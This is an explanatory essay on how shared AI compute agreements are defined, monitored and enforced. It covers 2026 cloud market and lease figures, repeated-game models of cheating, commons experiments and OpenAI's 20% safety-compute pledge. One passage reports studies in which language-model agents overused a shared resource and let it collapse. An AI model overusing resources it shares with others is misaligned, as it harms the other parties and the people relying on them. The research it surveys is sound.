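# Monitoring and Enforcing Agreements on Shared AI Compute

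## What compute-sharing agreements are and who controls the supply

A compute-sharing agreement lets one party use computing power, or "compute", that another party controls. It sets out who may use the machines, how much, for how long and, sometimes, for what purpose. Compute includes both the capacity used to train an AI system and the capacity used to run the finished system for its users. Some agreements are contracts worth tens of billions of dollars, while others are lists in which managers divide a company's chips among its research teams.

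Compute-sharing agreements are common because most people who use the hardware do not own it. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, note that anyone who wants to run a computation on an AI chip must either possess the chip or, more commonly, rent access to it from a cloud provider. The controller is the party that can physically or legally grant, reduce or stop access, and the dependent party is the one whose work relies on that access.

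### Terms and units

An accelerator is a chip built for AI workloads. The most familiar are graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia and AMD design. Google designs the tensor processing unit (TPU), and Amazon designs Trainium. A cluster is a group of chips that work as a single system, usually in one data centre, because chips communicate less efficiently when they are far apart.

The basic unit of computing work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. Total work is measured in FLOP, and computing speed in FLOP per second. A chip-hour is the use of one chip for one hour.

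A training run can be measured in chip-hours or in FLOP. One startup backed by the investment firm Y Combinator needed 120 GPUs for a two-month run, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report. Over 60 days, that comes to 120 × 24 × 60 = 172,800 chip-hours. If each chip sustains an assumed 4 × 10^14 operations per second, one chip-hour yields 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP and the whole run about 2.5 × 10^23. Chips half as fast would do half the work in the same number of chip-hours.

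Builders and landlords often measure capacity in megawatts instead, because electricity limits how many chips a site can run. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, or roughly 1.3 kilowatts a chip, before networking, storage and cooling.

### Four kinds of agreement

The largest agreements are leases between companies. In May 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to rent capacity from SpaceX, which had acquired the AI developer xAI earlier in the year. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to SpaceX's share prospectus, excerpted in Willison (2026). SpaceX also disclosed in that excerpt that it was training its own model, Grok 5, at one of the two sites where Anthropic rents capacity. The companies have since enlarged the deal several times.

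A second kind is a budget inside one company, usually with no contract. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back the researcher Noam Shazeer. Less than two years later, Hindustan Times reports, he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute allocation in favour of another project, and he left for OpenAI shortly afterwards. Google has a formal allocation process, but people familiar with it told the reporters that the co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides it for projects he thinks are important.

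In a public or academic pool, an operator shares capacity among users who could not afford their own. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues suggest in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that governments could direct compute to academics, startups and poorer countries. After the search for those 120 GPUs, Y Combinator set up a similar but private cluster, which it reserves for the startups it backs.

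Arrangements between states are the most speculative of the four. Heim and colleagues describe two proposals. In the first, an alliance of governments would buy a large reserve of compute and release or withhold capacity to influence the pace of AI progress. In the second, several parties would share control of a training run by each holding part of a cryptographic key, so the run could start only with their joint approval.

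The four arrangements differ most in what the injured party can do when an agreement is broken. A company that rents compute can sue its provider. A research team inside Google can only appeal to the managers who cut its allocation, and users of a shared pool depend on the operator's own rules. No court can reliably compel a government to reconnect another government's chips.

### Four properties of compute, tested against 2026

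Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or talent because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because its supply chain is concentrated. They wrote mainly for policymakers, and several of the nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, which has its own interest in how governments treat compute. The same properties matter in private agreements, since a promise about compute is enforceable only if somebody can see the machines, count them and cut off access to them.

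Large amounts of compute are detectable because they need large buildings and a lot of electricity. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues described AI supercomputers that drew up to dozens of megawatts. Anthropic's first lease from SpaceX alone covered more than 300 megawatts, so the largest sites have become easier to detect. Small clusters are harder to find. This spring Eric Park of San Francisco Compute, a firm that vets data centres and rents out their capacity, found AI servers in what looked like a converted chicken coop, Hindustan Times reports. Even a small cluster can be enough to train or fine-tune a smaller model.

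Sastry and colleagues also concede that finding a data centre does not reveal what is running inside it. This is the more serious gap for the parties to an agreement, because they usually know where the cluster is but may not know whose job is running on it or for what purpose. Chip tracking only partly addresses this problem.

Whoever holds a chip can exclude others from using it by disconnecting it from the network or the power supply, although operators normally block a user through software. Scarcity has made this power more valuable since 2024. Cloud providers now ask startups for multi-year contracts with upfront payments that often reach 30%, and Meta debated whether to supply chips to Anthropic but decided against it for now. Cutting off access does not recover what a user has already produced, a limit that follows from the distinction Sastry and colleagues draw between hardware and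 information. A trained model is a file, and a user who exceeded its share to produce one may have copied the file elsewhere before anyone closes the account.

The third property, quantifiability, holds well for the hardware. Anyone with access can count the chips, and each chip model has a known speed, memory capacity and communication bandwidth. But the public figures for the largest agreements of 2026 are mostly in dollars. Anthropic's prospectus gives neither gigawatts nor the split among chip types, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Dollars are a poor measure of compute when prices change. Hindustan Times cites an estimate by the consultancy SemiAnalysis that the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose 60% in a year. A budget that bought 1,000 chip-hours before the rise buys 625 after it.

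The evidence on the supply chain is older. Sastry and colleagues put the share of TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, at about 90% of contract manufacturing for the most advanced chips in 2020. One Dutch company, ASML, made all the lithography machines used in this production, and Nvidia designed over 90% of data-centre GPUs. The Nvidia figure is now the most misleading because it covers only GPUs. Anthropic also runs its models on TPUs and Trainium chips, and TPUs are the largest item among its commitments. But a wider choice of designs does not remove the manufacturing bottleneck, and it gives a renter little information about the companies it deals with directly, which own the data centres.

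### Overuse and withdrawal

Economists class fisheries and open pastures as common-pool resources because what one user takes, another cannot have, and it is hard to keep users out. Compute has the first feature, since, as Sastry and colleagues point out, two parties cannot use the same computing power at the same time. If four teams share 1,000 chips equally and one of them runs jobs on 400, the other three fall from 250 chips each to 200. That team gains 150 chips while each of the others loses only 50, so each of them has less reason to complain than the first has to continue.

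Overfishing reduces the stock that breeds the next year, but overusing a shared cluster leaves the chips much as they were, so full capacity is available again once the excess stops. Lost time cannot be recovered, though, because unused chip-hours cannot be stored. A team that misses its slot before a deadline may find extra capacity the following month worthless.

The larger difference is that the controller of a cluster can cut off a dependent party in an afternoon, even if that party has kept to its share, whereas nobody can cut one village off from a fishery that quickly. Overuse and withdrawal therefore need separate treatment. Overuse is a breach in which a user takes more than its share or uses the compute for a forbidden purpose. Withdrawal occurs when a controller unilaterally reduces, degrades or ends access, and it is a breach only if the agreement forbids it. Shazeer's team at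 Google experienced a withdrawal, but nothing in the published account suggests that Google had promised not to make one.

The controller can respond to overuse by throttling the user or suspending the account. A dependent party has no such control when the controller withdraws compute, so it needs a remedy outside the cluster, such as money it can claim, a second supplier, or enough notice to move its work. The controller can also detect violations more easily, because it usually runs the meters and can spot a user who exceeds a quota. A dependent party notices at once when its access ends, but it may take weeks to establish that a cluster is slow because of a decision rather than a fault.

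### Who holds the supply

Three companies dominate the market for rented computing. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon Web Services had 26% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, for a total of 61%, according to Synergy Research Group estimates in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Alibaba and Oracle had 4% each and SpaceX had 3%, while Anthropic entered the ranking as a seller with 2%. The leading three's combined share was down from 63% a year earlier (Synergy Research Group, *Cloud Market Share Trends*, 2025), while the market grew by 55% to $168 billion for the quarter.

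These market shares cover more than AI compute. AI-specific services make up only about a third of the market that Synergy measures, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). The figures also measure customer spending, so they leave out the chips that Google or Meta run for their own models. They show which cloud providers are large, but not how much AI capacity each one could withhold.

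Anthropic's prospectus, filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, describes its dependence on its compute suppliers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic, compete with it, have invested in it and buy its products. Anthropic warned investors that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and could learn about its business from the capacity it orders, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. SpaceX also competes with Anthropic, through Grok. Forkast reports that AMD is committing up to $5 billion in equity investment alongside its chips.

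The amounts below come from the breakdown by Tom's Hardware. They mix sums that Anthropic must pay with ceilings and forecasts.

| Supplier | Amount | Nature of the figure | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of TPUs) | About $161.2 billion | Fixed rent, before interest | Five-year leases, the first from 2026 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | Minimum | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | Minimum | May 2026 to April 2036 |
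| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Minimum | November 2026 to May 2033 |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Stated total; $34.9 billion depends on Lambda securing a site in time | Into 2034 |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Maximum | Into 2029 |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Maximum; payable as capacity arrives | Into 2033 |
| Google and other TPU providers | $125–150 billion | Estimate; depends on capacity made available | Deliveries 2028 to 2031 |
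| AMD | Over $20 billion expected | No fixed dollar commitment | From 2027 |

The minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft total $269.4 billion. They are take-or-pay, meaning the buyer pays for reserved capacity whether or not it uses it. Zvi quotes a Wall Street Journal account of an earlier draft that applied the words "regardless of actual usage" to all three contracts. With the Broadcom rent, the fixed payments total about $430.6 billion, a little over half of the $782–807 billion that Tom's Hardware gets by adding every row. The rent figure is somewhat uncertain because Forlini gives $125.2 billion for five-year lease rent, which would lower the fixed total to $394.6 billion.

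The remaining figures are less firm. The SpaceX figure is the clearest example, because either side can end that arrangement on 90 days' notice after initial periods that expire in early 2027.

Headline totals often don't distinguish between minimum and maximum commitments. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the cloud commitments at "at least $475 billion", but they add up to that much only if the maximums for SpaceX and Nscale are counted as minimums. Anthropic's own total isn't available as a check because the public version of the filing omits it (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, 2026).

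Anthropic is also less diversified than its list of suppliers suggests. Broadcom's leases and Google's cloud contract both provide TPUs, so about 64% of the fixed money pays for chips that Google designed. But Google does not directly control all of these chips, because whoever runs the building has immediate control of leased equipment. Anthropic is arranging for outside partners to manage such sites on its behalf. Google's influence there comes from designing and supplying future chips.

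Anthropic has more at stake in these agreements than Amazon or Google. Spread evenly over the term, Amazon's minimum is worth $11 billion a year, about 6% of the $184 billion in annualized sales that Haranas reports for Amazon's cloud business. Google's is worth about $15.6 billion a year, or about 13% of Google Cloud's annualized sales. Losing Anthropic would hurt either company, and their shares in Anthropic give them another reason to keep it supplied. Anthropic has built software that moves work between different chips and clouds, which would limit the harm from losing any one supplier. But it also told investors that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute, so it has little spare capacity to move the work to.

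## Testing whether an agreement would hold without enforcement

An agreement is self-enforcing if every party does better by keeping it than by breaking it, even when no outside authority would punish a breach. Chip budgets inside a company and arrangements between states have to be self-enforcing, because no court will enforce them. Commercial leases also benefit from being self-enforcing, because a court can award damages but might do so only long after the customer has missed the deadline it needed the chips for.

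### Why cheating pays in a single period

Suppose two companies share a cluster and each promises to use no more than half of it. If both comply, each earns $10 million a month. If only one complies, it earns $4 million and the company that overuses the cluster earns $14 million. If both overuse it, their jobs delay one another and each earns $6 million.

Each company does better by overusing the compute, whatever the other does. If the other complies, a company gets 14 by overusing instead of 10 by complying. If the other overuses, it gets 6 instead of 4. Both companies therefore overuse and get 6 each, although they would each get 10 if both complied. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to comply doesn't change the payoffs, so both companies still have the same incentive to overuse.

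Repetition changes the calculation, because a company that cheats this month may lose the other's cooperation in every later month.

### How likely detection has to be

Whether that threat is strong enough depends on five quantities:

- C is a party's payoff per period while everyone complies.
- T is its payoff in a period when it cheats and the others comply.
- P is its payoff per period after the agreement breaks down.
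- d, the discount factor, is the value today of one unit of payoff that arrives next period. It lies between 0 and 1, and it is lower if the parties are impatient or expect the relationship to end.
- p, the detection probability, is the chance that the others discover a breach in the period when it happens.

T is larger than C, which is larger than P. We assume that the others never accuse an honest party, and that if they discover a breach, they stop cooperating permanently from the next period.

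A party that always complies earns C now, dC next period, d²C in the period after that, and so on, which adds up to C/(1−d). Let V be the value of cheating in every period until the others find out. The cheat earns T now. With probability p it then faces a permanent breakdown, worth P/(1−d). With probability 1−p it is back where it started and can expect V again. Therefore:

V = T + d[pP/(1−d) + (1−p)V]

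Solving for V gives:

V = [T + dpP/(1−d)] / [1 − d(1−p)]

Cheating does not pay if C/(1−d) is at least as large as V. Multiplying both sides by (1−d) and by the denominator of V gives C(1−d+dp) ≥ T(1−d) + dpP. Moving the terms that contain p to one side leaves dp(C−P) ≥ (T−C)(1−d), and so:

p ≥ (T−C)(1−d) / (d(C−P))

The same threshold applies to a party that plans to cheat only once. It gains T−C now and, with probability p, loses C−P in every later period. That loss is worth d(C−P)/(1−d) today, and the threshold is the point where p times the loss equals the gain.

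With C = 10, T = 14, P = 6 and d = 0.9, the required detection probability is 4 × 0.1 / (0.9 × 4) = 1/9, or about 0.11. Cheating would be worth 140 if nobody ever checked, but at this probability it is worth 100, the same as permanent compliance. If a period is a month, fairly loose monitoring is enough, because a breach at this probability lasts nine months on average before anyone notices it.

If a lasting shortage raises the payoff from cheating, T, to 30, the required probability becomes 20 × 0.1 / (0.9 × 4), or about 0.56, and the parties must detect a typical breach in under two months. If T rises above 46, the required probability exceeds 1, so even certain detection would not deter cheating. An agreement is therefore hardest to sustain when compute is scarce, and a year of compliance while chips are plentiful is weak evidence that it will survive a shortage.

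The table varies the other assumptions.

| Case | T | P | d | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditions | 14 | 6 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| Lasting shortage | 30 | 6 | 0.9 | 0.56 |
| Lasting shortage that also makes breakdown costlier | 30 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.28 |
| Ordinary conditions, relationship may end | 14 | 6 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| Lasting shortage, relationship may end | 30 | 6 | 0.72 | None is enough |

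The third case matters because a long shortage also makes the shared compute harder to replace. A company that would lose access by cheating therefore has more reason to comply, which partly offsets the temptation to cheat. A brief spike in demand doesn't have this effect, because the company gains from cheating while prices are high and loses access later, when compute is back to its ordinary price.

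In the last two cases, the parties have a one-in-five chance each month of separating for unrelated reasons, which cuts d from 0.9 to 0.72. The 90-day exit clause in Anthropic's lease from SpaceX creates a risk of this kind. A known end date also weakens the incentive to cooperate, because a party that cheats in the final month has no future cooperation to lose. If both sides expect cheating in the final month, they also have no future cooperation to lose by cheating the month before. In strict theory, the same reasoning applies to every earlier month, back to the first.

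The formula also applies to a controller that breaks a promise not to withdraw compute. Cutting access outright is nearly certain to be detected, so whether the promise holds depends on what the controller itself would lose. With the ordinary payoffs above and p = 1, the controller must lose at least 0.44 per period for the promise to hold. A cloud company that can resell the chips within days may lose less than that, in which case better monitoring would not help its customer.

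### When nobody can tell cheating from bad luck

The formula assumes that the parties never raise a false alarm, but a cluster can slow down because a switch failed, not only because one user took too much. Cartels have a similar problem. Their members agree to limit production and keep prices high, but each gains by exceeding its quota, and they usually cannot ask a court to enforce the deal.

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose members see the market price but not each other's output. A low price may mean that a member overproduced or that demand was weak. The members agree on a trigger price. Whenever the price falls below it, they all spend a fixed period producing what they would without a cartel, then resume cooperation. In an earlier model by James Friedman, which Green and Porter discuss, the firms abandon cooperation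 permanently, as in the formula above. Without random shocks, that threat is enough to prevent cheating, so the firms never have to carry it out.

With random shocks, price wars break out even though no member ever cheats. The members know that weak demand caused the low price but still carry out the punishment. If they excused low prices, each member could overproduce without risk in all other periods.

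Using the symbols already defined, Green and Porter's value of membership is:

V = P/(1−d) + (C−P) / [1 − d + (d − d^L)F]

Here F is the chance that a period of cooperation ends with a price below the trigger, and the price war that follows lasts L−1 periods. The first term is what a firm would earn without a cartel, and the second is the extra profit from cooperating, which shrinks as price wars become longer or more frequent. A firm that produces more than its quota raises its current profit but also raises F. The quota holds only if the current profit from producing one more unit is no greater than the expected loss from the higher risk of a price war.

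Green and Porter give an example with weekly prices, in which F is 0.025 and each price war lasts ten weeks. Cooperation then lasts 40 weeks on average, so the firms spend a fifth of their time punishing one another even though none has cheated. They say these values are close to Porter's estimates for the American railway cartel of the 1880s. With C = 10, P = 6 and d = 0.9, membership is worth about 95 under the formula instead of 100, so noise lowers the value of membership even when the agreement holds.

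They also cite a result that a cartel with noisy information does best by restricting output less than a monopolist would, giving up some profit in good times to make price wars rarer and shorter. For a compute pool with poor meters, this is an argument for quotas that leave some slack and suspensions that end on a fixed date.

Green and Porter's model assumes that members cannot single out a suspect, so everyone suffers when cooperation stops. This roughly describes two rivals that run their own data centres and know only approximately how much power the other draws. It fits a shared cloud less well, because the operator can normally see which account used the chips and throttle only that one. The model also assumes that the industry is stable over time, which is hard to claim for the fast-growing cloud market.

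### Shortages and booms

Green and Porter's price wars follow weak demand, but Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, found that the temptation to cheat is often greater when demand is high. A cheat profits from the boom immediately, while the punishment comes later, perhaps after the boom has ended. The cartel in their model responds by demanding less of its members during the boom, accepting lower prices and profits so that they have less to gain by cheating.

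A compute lease can apply the same idea through its price. Suppose a landlord could quietly divert some of a tenant's chips to a buyer who pays more. If the rent is fixed, a shortage raises T to 30 while C stays at 10. If the rent rises partly with the market, C might reach 16 while the shortage lasts, and the detection probability needed falls from 0.56 to about 0.16. The tenant pays the higher rent, so the clause works only if the tenant still prefers the lease to its alternatives. Landlords with fixed-price leases signed before the past year's rise in chip rental prices now face this kind of temptation.

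The historical evidence for price wars in booms is mixed. Rotemberg and Saloner say their theory fits the railways of the 1880s, the car industry of the 1950s and cement prices. Green and Porter cite the same railways in support of a theory in which prices collapse after weak demand, so the railway case doesn't show which theory is right. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames* tested the idea on data from manufacturing industries and found little sign of price wars in either booms or recessions. But it found that prices moved more strongly against the business cycle in industries with high margins, as Rotemberg and Saloner predict.

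The same study found that profit margins in concentrated industries were closer to what firms would earn in a single round of competition than to monopoly levels. This is a reason to doubt that a handful of compute companies would cooperate simply because they are few and meet often. The point about timing applies to compute more easily, because it requires only that a shortage raise the gain from cheating by more than it raises the value of future cooperation.

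### Why self-enforcing treaties are small or shallow

Having more parties creates a further difficulty, because a state can stay out of an agreement and still benefit from the restraint of those that join. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) studied treaties that no third party can enforce. He used two models, one that jointly determines the number of signatories, the terms and the behaviour of non-signatories, and another that is a repeated game. Both imply that when many countries share a resource, a treaty achieves little more than having no treaty.

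Suppose 20 states could each limit their largest training runs. A state that adopts a limit loses 10, but its limit gives each of the 20 states, including itself, a safety benefit of 4. If all 20 adopted limits, each would have a net gain of 20 × 4 − 10 = 70. If only two did, each would receive 8 and lose 10, so they would not adopt limits. If three did, each would receive 12 and lose 10, for a net gain of 2. If one of the three left, the other two would give up their limits, so all three have a reason to stay. A fourth state has no reason to join, since it receives 12 by staying out and would have a net gain of only 16 − 10 = 6 by joining. The treaty therefore stops at three members.

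If the benefit of each limit falls to 0.6, limits become worthwhile only when 17 states take part, because 17 × 0.6 is 10.2. The treaty is much larger, but each member gains only 0.2, and even with full participation each state would gain no more than 2. In this example, a treaty attracts many members only when they gain little from it.

Barrett's repeated game also requires the agreement to be "renegotiation-proof", meaning that after a breach, the injured parties must not be better off forgiving the cheat and carrying on. The permanent breakdown in the earlier formula fails this test because it also cuts the honest party's payoff from 10 to 6. If both sides expect to resume cooperating after three months, the probability of detection needed to deter cheating in ordinary conditions rises from 0.11 to 0.41, and during the shortage even certain detection is not enough.

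In a later paper, *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) argued that a climate treaty must enforce both participation and compliance, and that tightening the Kyoto Protocol's limits alone would achieve neither. Trade restrictions could be used for enforcement, but he warned that strong ones may lack credibility and legitimacy. He recommended splitting the problem into separate, linked agreements on individual gases.

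A pact among three or four companies avoids part of this problem, because each member knows that its departure could end the arrangement. But companies outside the pact would still benefit from the members' restraint, and small groups don't always cooperate better. *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism* describes experiments by Isaac, Walker and Williams in which people chose how much to pay into a fund that benefited everyone. When each member got back 30% of every unit that anyone contributed, groups of 40 and 100 came closer to the best outcome than groups of 4 and 10. When each member got back 75%, group size made no significant difference.

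### What people do in the laboratory

Strict game theory predicts that talking will not help, since people can break their promises. It also predicts that nobody will pay to punish a cheat when everyone else shares the benefit. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested both predictions in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, using groups that shared a common-pool resource. Some groups could talk, either once or repeatedly. Others could fine one another but not talk. A third set talked once and could then fine one another in later rounds.

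*Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) describes the design of these experiments and reports results. In each round, every subject received 10 or 25 tokens and divided them between the shared resource and a safe alternative worth five cents a token. The resource's yield eventually fell as the group put more into it. In the sessions with repeated talk, subjects played ten rounds in silence, then met face to face before each later round and decided privately at their terminals. Afterwards they learned the group's total but not who had invested what. In the sessions with fines, subjects could see individual decisions and pay 5 to 20 cents to impose a fine of 10 to 80 cents.

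| Conditions | Tokens | Share of maximum return | Defection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No talk or fines | 10 | 37% | – |
| No talk or fines | 25 | −3% | – |
| Repeated talk | 10 | Close to 100% | 5% |
| Repeated talk | 25 | 62% | 13% |
| Fines without talk | 25 | 39%, a gain that fees and fines wiped out | – |
| One discussion, then fines | 25 | 85%, or 69% after fees and fines | – |
| Group wrote its own agreement and fines | 25 | 93% | 4% |
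| Group declined to do so | 25 | 56% | 42% |

Talking had a much larger effect than theory predicts. Subjects agreed on a joint plan, mostly kept to it, and scolded whoever had broken it without knowing who that was. But they kept their agreements less often when the temptation to break them was greater. Subjects with 25 tokens each could take much more from the pool than those with 10, and they broke their word more than twice as often.

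Fines without discussion achieved little. Subjects mostly fined the heaviest users, but some who had been fined took revenge on people they suspected of having punished them. Fines worked much better after the group had discussed its goals. Groups that chose their own rules did best, though only four of the six groups offered that choice accepted it. These four may have been more cooperative from the start, so the gap between 93% and 56% probably overstates the effect of the rules.

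Other experiments have produced different results on punishment. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (working paper 1999, revised version published 2000), Fehr and Gächter found that people punish free riders heavily even when it costs them money and brings no material benefit. The further a free rider fell below the group's standard, the more the others punished them. Experiments of this kind persuaded many economists that groups could police themselves.

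Nikiforakis repeated the experiment but let punished participants retaliate. Contributions then fell steadily towards zero, at about the same rate as in groups without punishment, whether the groups stayed the same or changed. Large AI companies could also retaliate against each other, since they may be each other's suppliers, customers, shareholders and rivals at once. A supplier that reports a customer for overuse could lose that customer's business elsewhere.

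The effect of punishment also depends on how payoffs change with cooperation. In *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, Cason and Gangadharan (2016) noted that earlier successes with punishment came from games in which each extra unit of cooperation always had the same value. In their more realistic setting, where that value varied, punishment did not improve cooperation or the yield from the resource, with or without discussion, while informal agreements were significantly more effective. A shared cluster resembles their setting more than Fehr and Gächter's, because a little overuse may harm nobody while heavy overuse can delay every job in the queue. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) reports a similar conclusion from a game in which participants collected tokens on a shared screen.

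Penalties imposed from outside can make matters worse. Beckenkamp and Ostmann reported in 1999 that moderate sanctions reduced overuse of a shared resource, while heavier ones could increase it, possibly because subjects thought them unfair. Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis found in 2000 that a lightly enforced quota worked in the first rounds but quickly lost its effect once subjects saw how little they would lose by breaching it. These results suggest that the parties should help set the size of any penalty.

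The evidence for talk applies most directly to research teams inside one company. Their leaders can meet every week, they lose colleagues' respect if they break a promise, and only a share of the chips is at stake. In her 2009 Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom described the people who overharvest in the laboratory as isolated and anonymous. Executives at large AI companies are neither, which is a reason for optimism. But they have billions of dollars at stake, their successors may not feel bound by a personal promise, and competition law limits what rivals may agree in private. The drop in returns from nearly 100% to 62% when the temptation grew is a better guide to their situation than the average success of talk.

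### Experiments with AI agents

Ostrom describes a 1997 software version of these experiments, in which Peter Deadman programmed artificial agents with simple rules of thumb like those the human subjects had reported using. The agents overused the resource in much the same pattern as people did, and they earned almost nothing in the 25-token version. A rule as simple as "invest more if the last round paid well" can therefore produce overuse without greed or careful calculation.

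*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) introduced the Governance of the Commons Simulation, or GovSim. It places language-model agents in three resource-sharing scenarios, where they decide how much to take and discuss the results. All but the most powerful models of the time failed to sustain the resource, and even the best did so in fewer than 54% of runs. Communication was key to success, as it had been with people. Disturbing an established group increased inequality among the agents and sometimes ended their cooperation.

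Some of these failures may have little to do with temptation. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) suggests that agents in its five-agent runs may fail to predict the long-term effects of their choices. One version of the test therefore tells each agent how much the group can take before the resource begins to shrink. An agent that needs this information has made a forecasting error, whereas the repeated-game condition assumes that the parties forecast correctly and cheat because they benefit from it.

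Later work has examined institutions that might help. In 2025 Hugo Dante compared agents with and without sanctions. In 2026 Siyue Ren and colleagues studied reputation, and Ryan Faulkner and colleagues studied elected leaders. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) uses GovSim again to study self-governance through executable rules.

GovSim's survival rates come from 2024 models and are weak evidence about current ones. The simulations also have limited relevance to companies, because all five agents in a run use the same underlying model, while two AI developers have different owners, products and amounts of spare capacity. They are more relevant to a cluster where several AI agents submit jobs for their users. The cluster's operator could run the same kind of test before letting the agents set their own quotas.

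## Defining the obligation so that a breach can be recognised

The detection probability in the previous section assumes that the parties agree on what counts as a breach. If one reading of a promise requires 20 chips this year and another requires none until the final year, even perfect meters cannot show whether the provider has broken it. A drafter therefore has to settle six things: the unit, the baseline from which the parties calculate the amount, the schedule, the quality of the compute, the permitted exceptions, and who keeps the record. A pledge by OpenAI gave only a percentage, a baseline date and a four-year period.

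### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team called Superalignment to find ways for people to control AI systems much smarter than they are. In *Introducing Superalignment*, the company promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune article based on about six anonymous sources, then reported that the team had never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI held in July 2023. The sources said OpenAI reset its compute budgets every quarter and the team's budget stayed far below the pledge. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between budget meetings, but executives routinely refused the team's requests.

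One source told Kahn that OpenAI never gave the team a clear way to calculate the 20%. The figure might have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year for four years. It might also have meant 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

To compare these readings, suppose OpenAI started with 100 units of compute and its fleet grew 2.5-fold each year, with each increase arriving at the start of the year. One unit is a fixed amount of capacity running for a full year. Each percentage in the table is a share of that year's fleet.

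| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet | 100 | 250 | 625 | 1,562.5 | 2,537.5 |
| 20 units every year | 20 (20%) | 20 (8%) | 20 (3.2%) | 20 (1.3%) | 80 |
| 5 units every year | 5 (5%) | 5 (2%) | 5 (0.8%) | 5 (0.3%) | 20 |
| Back-loaded | 1 (1%) | 1 (0.4%) | 1 (0.2%) | 17 (1.1%) | 20 |
| 20% of the growing fleet | 20 (20%) | 50 (20%) | 125 (20%) | 312.5 (20%) | 507.5 |

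Safety research gets about 25 times as much compute under the most generous reading as under the least generous. Under the back-loaded version, OpenAI could deliver all 20 units in the fourth year by lending out its whole fleet for less than five days.

The words "secured to date" rule out the last row, but many people could easily have missed them. The South China Morning Post described the pledge as 20% of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years". Leike himself wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount", in a tweet quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). "Secured" is also ambiguous. If OpenAI had 100 units running in July 2023 and a signed contract for another 150, its secured compute could be 100 or 250 units, which would make the 20% share 20 or 50 units.

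Kahn's evidence shows a breach on only one reading of the pledge. The team existed for about ten months, all within the first year. If the pledge meant 20 units every year, OpenAI was breaking it. If it meant 5 units a year, the evidence doesn't settle the question, because a team that received 6 units would have had more than it was owed and still been far short of 20. On the back-loaded reading, OpenAI has until July 2027 to deliver most of the compute, so it could have refused nearly every request in the first year without breaching the pledge.

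In July 2024 five US senators asked OpenAI whether it planned to honour its pledge and, if not, what percentage it was devoting to safety research (US Senate, 2024). OpenAI replied that it would continue to uphold the pledge "over multiple years" (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). Because the senators had asked for a percentage only if the answer was no, OpenAI could answer yes without giving one.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then described the 20% as compute for "safety efforts across the entire company", in a post reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*. The 2023 announcement partly supports him, because although its introduction tied the compute to the new team's effort, OpenAI said further down that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI also reserved the 20% for aligning superintelligent systems, and described that work as additional to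 its existing work on the safety of models like ChatGPT. Altman's description would let OpenAI count that existing work towards the pledge.

Kahn's sources asked for anonymity because they feared losing their jobs or their equity. Their account matches Leike's public statement when he resigned that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". But the article gives no figure for the share the team received, and the sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it worsened after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, while another said it had existed from the start.

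A broad definition of safety also lets companies count routine costs as research. In August 2026 OpenAI said that new safety monitoring of its models added about 20% to computing costs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). This 20% is unrelated to the 2023 figure. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that it is compute added to the model use that OpenAI monitors, and that OpenAI does not claim to spend 20% of its chips on alignment. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and monitors work that takes up 50 of them, which requires another 10 units. Under a loose definition, the company could count those 10 units as half of a 20% safety pledge, even though none of them went to research.

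### The cut to Noam Shazeer's team at Google

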